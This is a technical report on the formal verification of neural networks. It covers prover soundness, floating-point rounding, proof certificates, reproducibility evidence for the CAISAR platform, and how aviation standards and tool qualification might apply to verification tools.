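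The 2026 competition included a new version of the benchmark with 60 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 59 and received one penalty, Vibecheck solved 53 with none, and NeuralSAT solved 27 and received eight. Some of the nine penalties may be for unusable counterexamples rather than unsound proofs. The new version uses only two simple networks with ReLU units. It has no average pooling, tanh or transformers, where the original benchmark exposed faults. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the new version, and their prover found 45 of the hidden counterexamples, so these were apparently no longer hard for it to find.

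Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logical formulas as small networks. The correct answers are known because 50 of the formulas have a solution and 50 do not. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. This is good evidence that these provers handle small ReLU networks correctly, but it doesn't test the code they use for other kinds of layer.

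### Networks that round and proofs that do not

A prover without bugs can still return a Valid that fails in use, because many provers ignore the rounding in the deployed network. An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0.5 and 1 that computes

$$y = \max\big(0,\; (x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216\big)$$

and require $y$ to be at least 0.5. Over the real numbers, the two large constants cancel, so $y = x$ and the property is valid. In single precision, the number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The first addition rounds back to 16,777,216 and $y$ is 0 for every permitted input. Two provers that reason about real numbers would agree on Valid, yet the deployed network would violate the property every time.

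If the software that runs the network first merges the two additions into one, $y$ equals $x$ again and the property holds. Such rearrangements are common. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists several reasons why the same ONNX file can produce different numbers: software fuses layers, parallel hardware changes the order of additions, and some libraries choose between convolution algorithms while they run. ONNX does not fix the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore argues that the full-precision model is the wrong target for provers' bounds.

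Ordinary networks do not contain constants like these, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. A tiny error changes the verdict only if the output lies very close to the limit. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can search efficiently for inputs on which rounding breaks a property that a prover had declared valid, and they found such inputs for two provers. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a prover cannot detect if it ignores rounding. For an assessor who receives a network from a supplier, this means that a safety margin on the output protects against small accidental errors but not against a network designed to produce large ones.

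"Floating-point sound" can mean that a prover accounts for rounding in its own calculations, or that it also accounts for rounding in the deployed network. To account for its own rounding, the prover rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its bounds still contain the true value. This makes its verdict reliable for the real-number network. To cover the deployed network too, it must add the network's rounding errors for every order of operations that the hardware might use.

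PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness but do not specify in their competition entries which of these two meanings they intend. In 2025 they made the claim without restriction, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026 they limited it to runs on a CPU, but they entered that year's competition on a machine with a graphics processor. PyRAT's 2026 results may therefore lack this guarantee. The entry for α,β-CROWN lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic as options but includes no guarantee about rounding errors.

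The most direct alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point arithmetic, with tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such tools on 912 tasks. Among the tools that gave no wrong answers in their basic configuration, ESBMC did best. It settled 162 tasks, or 18%, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled 371 correctly but raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo was the only tool to return false proofs, between 10 and 27 depending on how it modelled the mathematical library.

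Researchers are still developing provers that account for rounding from the start. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) concerns robustness proofs based on how fast a network's output can change, and cites a mixed-integer programming method that is sound for floating-point arithmetic. Until such methods handle larger networks, an engineer who gets Valid from two mainstream provers can't rule out that both ignored the same rounding errors.

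### How a certificate works

A certificate lets someone check a Valid verdict without trusting the prover that returned it. Marabou can produce one for networks with Relu and several other activation functions made of straight-line pieces. The small absolute-value network from the beginning illustrates the method. Its input $x$ is between −1 and 1, and its output $y$ is the sum of $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$. To prove that $y$ is at most 1.5, Marabou would use the non-strict negation, $y \geq 1.5$, and show that no input satisfies it.

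The certificate is a tree that follows the prover's search. Here the prover splits on the first Relu unit, so the tree has one branch for $x \geq 0$ and one for $x \leq 0$. In the first branch, $h_1 = x$. There, $h_2$ must be 0 because $-x$ cannot be positive. The prover records this deduction as a lemma containing the starting bound, the derived bound and the rule that connects them. *PICID* (2025) describes lemmas of this form.

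At the end of each branch, the prover records a list of multipliers, one for each inequality. For $x \geq 0$, the relevant ones are:

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $x \leq 1$ | input range | 1 |
| $-y \leq -1.5$ | negated property | 1 |
| $y - h_1 - h_2 \leq 0$ | output layer | 1 |
| $h_1 - x \leq 0$ | this branch | 1 |
| $h_2 \leq 0$ | lemma | 1 |

The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. Every variable cancels on the left, and the right side sums to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the five inequalities together imply $0 \leq -0.5$. This is impossible, so this branch contains no counterexample. The other branch works the same way with $-x \leq 1$, $h_1 \leq 0$ and $h_2 + x \leq 0$.

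In general, if the inequalities are $Az \leq b$ and the multipliers are $\lambda$, the checker tests three conditions, which *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out:

$$\lambda \geq 0, \qquad \lambda^\top A = 0, \qquad \lambda^\top b < 0$$

Mathematicians call such a $\lambda$ a Farkas certificate. The checker also has to confirm that the branches cover every case, that each lemma follows from its rule, and that the inequalities come from the network and the query. It never has to search. If a bug in the prover changed the fourth multiplier to 2, the terms $h_1 - x$ would be left over and the checker would reject the certificate. A correct checker will not accept a false claim about the query, even if the prover is faulty.

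Each split adds branches to a Marabou proof, and every final branch needs its own multipliers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For example, a proof with a million final branches and 1,000 multipliers in each would fill 8 gigabytes at 8 bytes per number. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to make proofs smaller.

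Marabou's C++ checker uses floating point, so it could make rounding errors of its own. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a separate checker in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving them correct, and proved that it is sound. It calculates exactly but more slowly. A prover that works in floating point may supply multipliers for which the terms cancel only approximately, and an exact checker would reject these because they fail the second condition above. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a common certificate format based on exact fractions, so that one checker could work with several provers.

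### Where certificates are missing

Few provers produce certificates. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) compares provers and lists certificates for Marabou but not for α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT's developers have since published a method for generating and checking proofs. The competition's organisers describe requiring proofs for Valid verdicts as a longer-term goal, so entrants can still win without them. For now, an engineer often has to choose between a fast prover and one whose answers others can check.

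Even Marabou's certificates would not have caught its errors on SoundnessBench, because the certificates support only piecewise-linear functions. The errors involved tanh, which is a smooth curve, and transformers, which multiply variables together.

The same comparison lists certificates for neither CAISAR nor Vehicle. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls for languages such as Vehicle to incorporate verified checkers. Vehicle seems well placed to do this because it already runs Marabou and could store Marabou's certificates in its verification cache, where they could be checked along with the hashes. CAISAR also runs Marabou, but it uses other provers that may not produce certificates.

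### Proving parts of a prover correct

Certificates are attractive partly because it is so hard to prove that all of a prover's code is correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes such a proof as close to infeasible for a mature prover. Proving one critical component correct is more realistic.

VERAPAK cuts an input region into smaller boxes and passes them to other provers. If the cutting code lost a box, no prover would examine the inputs in it, and VERAPAK could return a false Valid even if every prover it called was sound. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) models this code in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks programs against their specifications.

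A proof in Dafny shows that cutting $M$ dimensions into $d$ parts each produces exactly $d^M$ boxes. It also shows that the boxes all lie inside the original region, that no two overlap except at their edges, and that their volumes add up to the original volume, which together rule out gaps. For example, cutting a 10-by-8 rectangle into four parts each way gives 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2, with a total area of 80. The model has about 400 lines, of which 100 describe the algorithm and the rest guide the proof. Dafny checks everything in 2 minutes and 8 seconds.

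They also proved that the process ends, because each box can be cut only a limited number of further times. The limit comes from the smallest positive number in single precision, $2^{-149}$. For one input with a range of 1, that allows 149 successive halvings and up to $2^{149}$ boxes, far more than any computer could process. In practice, a time limit will usually stop the run first.

The proof assumes that the provers VERAPAK calls are sound, that a NumPy sorting function works as documented, and that VERAPAK computes with real numbers. The last assumption is false for the Python program. If the program divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten parts in double precision, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at about 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies inside it, but a proof about real numbers cannot rule out a wider gap.

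Davis and colleagues therefore tested the Python code on 100,000 random regions and found no violation of the proved properties. They had to allow a relative tolerance of 0.0001 for rounding, so the tests could have missed a very thin gap. SoundnessBench showed that hidden counterexamples can also occupy very thin regions. The result makes a gross error in the cutting code unlikely, but the tests did not check the provers, which do the rest of the verification.

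### Which errors each check can catch

A second prover and a certificate protect against different causes of a false Valid:

| Cause of the false Valid | Second prover | Certificate with a sound, exact checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in one prover | caught if the other finds a counterexample | caught |
| Bug in a library that both provers use | usually missed | caught, unless the checker uses the library too |
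| Rounding in the prover's own calculations | sometimes caught | caught |
| Rounding in the deployed network | missed if both reason about real numbers | missed if the certificate does too |
| Faulty translation or network conversion | missed if both receive the same files | missed |
| Wrong specification | missed | missed |

The second prover exposes an error only if it returns a genuine counterexample. If it times out, the engineer learns nothing about the first verdict. A certificate is stronger evidence because checking it does not require another prover to find a counterexample. But the checker does not check whether the query is right, so it would accept a correct proof about a wrongly rescaled threshold. It would also accept a proof of `equality_up_to_delta` for networks with five outputs, even though that goal compares only the first output.

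To catch errors in the last two rows, an engineer has to test the path from the requirement to the query. One way, based on the idea behind SoundnessBench, is to give the platform a property known to be false. Suppose an ACAS Xu network gives COC a score of 200 for some input that $\phi_1$ covers. The engineer can temporarily lower the limit in the specification from 1500 to 100 and run the platform again. If the translation had failed to rescale the limit, the prover would search for a raw output of at least 100, which corresponds to a score of about 37,400. A sound prover would probably answer Valid, and the engineer would know that the translation was wrong.

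## Whether an assessor can reproduce the evidence

A company seeking approval for a system gives an assessor a claim, such as "this network satisfies $\phi_1$", and the files that support it. The assessor can reproduce the result in three ways, which differ in the effort they require and the errors they catch.

In a rerun, the assessor runs the company's package on another computer, with the same platform and prover, and compares the verdicts. This exposes missing files, undocumented changes and results that nobody obtained. It rarely exposes a bug in the prover or the translation, because the same software usually repeats the error.

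An assessor can cross-check a result by running the same specification on a different prover, which a platform makes easy. This can catch a bug in one prover, but it may miss a bug in the platform's translation, which produces the queries for both.

In a rebuild, the assessor writes a new specification from the natural-language requirement and translates it by a different method. If the company checked a property with CAISAR, the assessor could use Vehicle or write a VNN-LIB 2.0 query by hand. A rebuild takes the most work, but it also tests the specification.

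The preprint of the 2025 CAISAR paper contains an error that an assessor would find only by rebuilding the property. In the text, Alberti and colleagues describe the goal `equality_up_to_delta` as having four inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, but the code printed beside the text has five inputs and a tolerance of 0.125. An assessor who rebuilt the property from the text would test a limit 12.5 times as strict and might get a different verdict. A rerun or a cross-check would not reveal the error, because CAISAR reads only the code.

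### What the evidence has to include

| Item | Rerun | Cross-check | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement in words, with units and ranges | – | – | needed |
| Specification file | needed | needed | to compare |
| Network and dataset, with a hash of each | needed | needed | needed |
| Platform version and any patches | needed | needed | – |
| Prover version, patches and settings | needed | to compare | – |
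| Translated query and any edited network | to compare | to compare | to compare |
| Time limit, memory limit and hardware | needed | to compare | to compare |
| Verdict and time for each query | to compare | to compare | to compare |
| Counterexample or certificate | to check directly | to check directly | to check directly |

The hashes matter because a file name does not identify a network. A company may export the same network several times, or retrain it and keep the name.

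An assessor can check a counterexample or a certificate without running the prover, so the check doesn't depend on the prover's version, settings or speed. Without a certificate, the assessor has to repeat the whole search to confirm a Valid verdict.

### What CAISAR records

Girard-Satabin and colleagues offer CAISAR as an OCaml package, a Docker image and a Nix environment, according to the platform's README. A Docker image bundles a program with the libraries it needs, so it runs much the same way on different machines. Nix is a package manager that can rebuild software from a fixed list of exact dependencies. The package index publishes SHA-256 and SHA-512 hashes for version 5.0's source code, so an assessor can confirm that the company started from the official release.

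The README's Docker command downloads `laiser/caisar:pub`, a name without a version number. The developers can attach that name to a newer image at any time. A company should therefore record the image's digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents.

The Nix environment is better for a rerun years later, as long as the company keeps the list of dependencies and the original files remain available. According to the release history by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, CAISAR has had a Nix environment since version 1.0, and version 3.0 moved the Docker image onto it. Alberti and colleagues describe a Nix distribution that bundles CAISAR with Marabou and the provers written in Python, but call it experimental.

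Users can define named prover configurations in the file `caisar-detection-data.conf` and select one with the option `--prover-altern`. The ACAS Xu experiments used two for PyRAT, `ACAS` for normalised properties and `ACASd` for physical units. An assessor can't tell which settings these names refer to without the file, so the evidence should include it. Similarly, the `prover-precision` option in version 5.0 adjusts the balance between precision and speed, and an assessor needs the CAISAR version to know which settings it selects.

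The command is also part of the evidence. In the ACAS Xu example, the user names the network on the command line, with the option `-D model_filename:nets/onnx/ACAS_1_1.onnx`, rather than in the specification. The same command sets the time limit, memory limit, goal and prover.

Someone who received only `acasxu.why` would not know which of the 45 networks the company had checked.

CAISAR also has to turn each prover's output into a verdict, using rules in that prover's driver file. If a new version of the prover changes the wording of its output, the old rules may no longer match it, so a careful company would save the original output alongside CAISAR's verdict.

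Since version 4.0, other programs can send CAISAR a verification task as JSON and receive the result in the same format. Saved JSON files would let an assessor compare two runs automatically. Each build of CAISAR regenerates the schemas that define the permitted fields, so the package should include them too.

| Item | What CAISAR provides | What the applicant must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | a readable WhyML file | the file and any values from the command line |
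| Network and dataset | reads them from files | the files and their hashes |
| Platform | numbered releases with hashes | the version, image digest and patches |
| Provers | detects those installed | their versions and patches |
| Settings | named configurations | the configuration file |
| Edited network | exports it with `--onnx-out-dir` | the exported ONNX file |
| Translated query | logging for chosen components | the query |
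| Limits | options for time and memory | the values |
| Hardware | no documented record | processor, memory and graphics processor |
| Verdict | text or JSON | CAISAR's output and the prover's |

CAISAR can supply most of these items, but its release history mentions no function that calculates the hashes or gathers the files in one folder. Vehicle's verification cache at least stores hashes automatically. A company that uses CAISAR could write a short script to do both, but the assessor would then have to confirm that the saved files belong to the run that produced the verdict.

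### The first public artifact

Alberti and colleagues published a package of their experiments, *Artifact for CAV submission 169*, so an assessor can test CAISAR against this list. They prepared it for CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification that required tool papers to come with such a package (*Artifact Evaluation*, 2025). They eventually published the paper at iFM, a conference on formal methods held in Paris in November 2025.

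The artifact's page gives SHA-256 and MD5 hashes for the 262-kilobyte archive, which contains scripts, data, patches and instructions for building the environment with Docker. The experiments need about 35 gigabytes of disk space, and the build needs a network connection to download large libraries that the hashes do not cover. If someone changes or withdraws one of these libraries, a later build may fail or behave differently even though the archive's hashes still match. iFM's *Call for Artifacts* (2025) addresses this risk with a rule that authors specify fixed versions of external resources.

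Installation takes 15 to 20 minutes on a fast laptop from 2024. The ACAS Xu script takes about two hours. By default, it runs each case once with a 120-second limit, whereas the paper reports averages over three runs. An assessor with less time can check a single property with one command.

The README also describes the expected results. Each prover should return the same verdict for a property in normalised and physical units, or time out. The listed exceptions are maraboupy on $\phi_4$, $\phi_5$ and $\phi_9$, where its verdict changes from Valid to Invalid, and nnenum on $\phi_2$ and $\phi_6$, where it crashes in physical units. According to the README, provers should also not disagree with each other on the same property.

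That last expectation conflicts with the paper, in which nnenum and maraboupy give contradictory verdicts on four properties. An assessor who reproduced every verdict in the paper would therefore not get the result described in the README. A file listing the expected verdict for each query would avoid this confusion, and a program could check new results against it.

The preprint cites this artifact and includes an earlier table of ACAS Xu results. Across nnenum, maraboupy and PyRAT, 58 of the 60 outcomes match those in the version published at iFM. The table below shows the two that changed and three large differences in time:

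| Case | Preprint | iFM version |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum, $\phi_2$, physical units | Valid, 4 s | crash, 6 s |
| maraboupy, $\phi_6$, normalised | timeout, 551 s | Valid, 566 s |
| nnenum, $\phi_7$, normalised | Invalid, 4 s | Invalid, 119 s |
| maraboupy, $\phi_8$, normalised | Invalid, 1,808 s | Invalid, 8 s |
| maraboupy, $\phi_8$, physical units | timeout, 1,928 s | timeout, 248 s |

The README predicts the crash on $\phi_2$, which matches the later table but not the preprint. The change on $\phi_6$ probably comes from a longer time limit. The shortest timeouts rose from about 123 seconds to about 243, which suggests the limit doubled from 120 seconds to 240.

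The limit also seems to apply to each query rather than to the whole property, since maraboupy ran for 551 seconds on $\phi_6$ under a 120-second limit. This may also explain the strange times on $\phi_8$. A total of 1,808 seconds would fit 15 queries that each ran for 120 seconds without an answer and one that found a counterexample in 8 seconds. In the later experiment, the run may have stopped at the first counterexample. Only a log of the individual queries could confirm this, so the checklist includes the verdict and time for each one.

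The iFM version cites a newer artifact, in a separate record on the Zenodo repository. An assessor who wants to reproduce the published table should start from the newer artifact, because the first one does not cover plain Marabou, which the table includes. Based on the times in that table, three full runs would take about nine and a half hours.

### The patches to Marabou and nnenum

The Docker build applies one patch to Marabou and another to nnenum. The Marabou patch removes a requirement that all inputs have the same shape. The nnenum patch allows a network's input to appear more than once in its graph, as can happen when networks are merged. For example, `equality_up_to_delta` feeds the same input to two networks.

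In the paper, Alberti and colleagues say that CAISAR can use off-the-shelf provers without modifying them. In the README, they admit that the patches "somewhat" contradict this. They argue that the changes affect only the provers' front ends, which read the files, and leave the theory intact. They also planned to offer the changes to the developers of Marabou and nnenum.

Their argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the patched provers are correct. A prover's developers may have added a restriction because later code relies on it. If nnenum's code assumes that each input appears once, removing the check could produce a wrong verdict where there was a clear error message. Running the patched prover on merged networks with known answers would test this. An assessor should treat the patched nnenum as a separate version, and the evidence should include the patch.

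### Why a rerun can time out

A proof that finishes within the time limit on one computer may time out on a slower one. In the preprint, maraboupy proves the normalised $\phi_5$ in about 91 seconds. On a computer that takes a third longer, the same proof would need about 121 seconds and exceed the 120-second limit. The number of processor cores, the available memory and other running programs also affect how long a proof takes, and some provers depend heavily on a graphics processor.

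Times can also vary between runs on the same machine. When a prover runs several searches in parallel, they may finish in a different order each time, which can change how it splits the problem next. A poor early split can create many more cases to check.

A timeout in a rerun neither confirms nor contradicts the company's Valid verdict. For example, the first artifact's README suggests a 30-second limit to shorten the experiment on the goal `sequencing`, but warns that every prover should then time out, including maraboupy, which otherwise returns Invalid.

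The simplest precaution is for the company to report how long each query took and for the assessor to allow several times as long. Some general logic solvers can limit the number of steps instead of the running time, which makes the result depend less on the machine.

Conference reviewers already deal with these problems. At iFM, at least three reviewers examine each artifact. They briefly test whether it starts, then try to reproduce the experiments. A "functional" badge means the results can be reproduced in the supplied environment. For a "reusable" badge, the authors also have to explain how to reproduce the work outside that environment. The reviewers assess the package, not the research, so even a reusable badge does not mean that anyone has checked the property or the translation. An assessor for a safety-critical product also has to check both.

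### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the second part of the international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers formal methods. ISO/IEC published it in August 2023, and the first edition is still current. It is for developers who have to assess the robustness of their own networks.

The standard uses "stability" to mean how much a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Developers who use a stability criterion must state the range of inputs and outputs it covers and the property they expect to hold. For a digit classifier, they would state the permitted pixel values, the size of the change and the possible labels. A CAISAR specification can show all of these in a few lines.

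The standard also requires that, for an accurate comparison, networks perform the same task and the criterion cover the same domain and prove the same objective. A company that wants to show that a retrained network is still as robust as before must therefore keep the old specification. If one team followed the text of the CAISAR preprint and another followed the code, the mismatch between 0.01 and 0.125 would break the requirement of a shared objective.

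A clause on relevance, meaning how strongly each input affects the output, recommends a method, such as a vote, for resolving conflicting results. The clause concerns experts who disagree about whether a network bases its decisions on sensible features, so it does not justify a majority vote between provers.

The checklist above goes further than these clauses, which do not require prover versions, settings, hashes or a rerun. A company could define its domain and property exactly as they require and still supply a verdict that nobody else can reproduce.

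### Aviation rules still in preparation

Aviation standards for ordinary software rely on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. A trained network has no lines of code that implement a requirement such as "do not announce clear of conflict", so regulators need another basis for approval.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for the steps meant to show that the data and training process have produced a suitable model. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to identify concrete ways for applicants to demonstrate this. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the work, and EASA has published their final report. The agency has not finished its rules, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it was moving towards requirements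 for specific domains.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are also preparing a joint standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. Their joint committee dates from 2019 and includes industry, authorities and universities. A public consultation on the draft ran from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

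The committee had planned to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *FAA AI/ML Technical Exchange Meeting* (2025). In April, EUROCAE (2026) held a panel called "The first AI Standard is on its Way". But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from June, still lists ED-324 as under development, and EUROCAE does not appear to have announced its publication since. EUROCAE's target date for a document with supporting information is June 2027.

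In late 2026, applicants can prepare for ED-324 but cannot yet show that their evidence complies with its final text. The position in the United States also appears unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which evaluates current verification methods, describes uncertainty about how to use machine learning in aviation and certify it with confidence.

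### Whether the platform or the prover needs qualification

Aviation has an established standard for qualifying tools, DO-330, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Qualification is the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its intended use. A tool generally needs it if the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. DO-330 has five qualification levels. The strictest apply to tools that could introduce an error into critical flight software. Tools that could only fail to detect an error fall into the two lowest levels.

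Provers and platforms would normally belong in the two lowest levels because they analyse the network but do not produce it. But if a company installed one of CAISAR's merged networks in an aircraft, CAISAR would have produced part of the flight software and could belong in a stricter level.

A Valid verdict can be false because the prover accepted a false proof or because the platform sent it the wrong query. A company that wants to rely on the verdict without checking either program's output would therefore need to qualify both, either as separate tools or as one fixed combination.

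Checking the output can reduce this work. If the prover produces a certificate, the company could qualify the small certificate checker instead of the prover. An engineer could check the platform's translation by comparing the query with the specification. This is realistic for the normalised version of $\phi_1$, which has ten input bounds and one output condition, but not for 100 MNIST pictures, which lead to more than 2.8 million bounds. For those, a second translator from another team could generate the queries independently, and a program could compare the two sets.

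An Invalid verdict is simpler to check, because the company can replay the counterexample on the deployed network. Some provers may not need qualification. If the company bases its claim on PyRAT and uses nnenum only to look for contradictions, an undetected error in nnenum does not weaken PyRAT's proof.

Qualification applies to one version of a tool for a particular use. A company that qualified nnenum and then applied the artifact's patch would have to assess the change. CAISAR had three major releases in 2025, and version 5.0 fixed a bug in converting networks from NNet to ONNX. A company would probably qualify one version and keep it for years, but it would still have to check whether each newly discovered bug affected earlier verdicts.

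This is how the existing criteria for software tools would most naturally apply. ED-324 or EASA's future requirements may treat neural network provers differently.

### A readable specification and more software to trust

Alberti and colleagues argue that running several provers on one specification helps build a case that a program is correct. They also cite a guideline that Confiance.ai issued in March 2024 for assessing the trustworthiness of AI models with CAISAR, and mention a collaboration to connect the platform with requirements engineering. The readable specification helps an assessor most directly, because a reviewer who knows aircraft but not provers can compare it with the written requirement.

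A drawback of using CAISAR is the longer chain of software. Why3, CAISAR's interpreter, its graph editor and the code that writes the query all have to work correctly before a prover starts, and the driver has to interpret the prover's answer correctly afterwards. Each additional prover may need its own driver, command template and output code. An assessor who accepts CAISAR's verdict without looking at the query trusts all of this software.

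Companies that don't use a platform still have to translate their properties, which they may do by hand or with a private script that nobody outside the company has tested. An assessor may have more reason to trust CAISAR than such a script, because CAISAR's code is public and other people can report its bugs. But for a simple robustness property of one network, the script may be only 20 lines long. An assessor can read that in a few minutes, whereas reviewing CAISAR and Why3 would be a major project.

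The platform is more useful when a property involves physical units, a dataset or several networks, because a hand-written query is then harder to understand and easier to get wrong. If the translated query is short, the assessor can review the readable specification and check the query against it, without trusting the platform's translation. If the query is long, checking a random sample of its lines would catch a mistake that affects most of them, such as a wrong scale, but could easily miss a single wrong bound.
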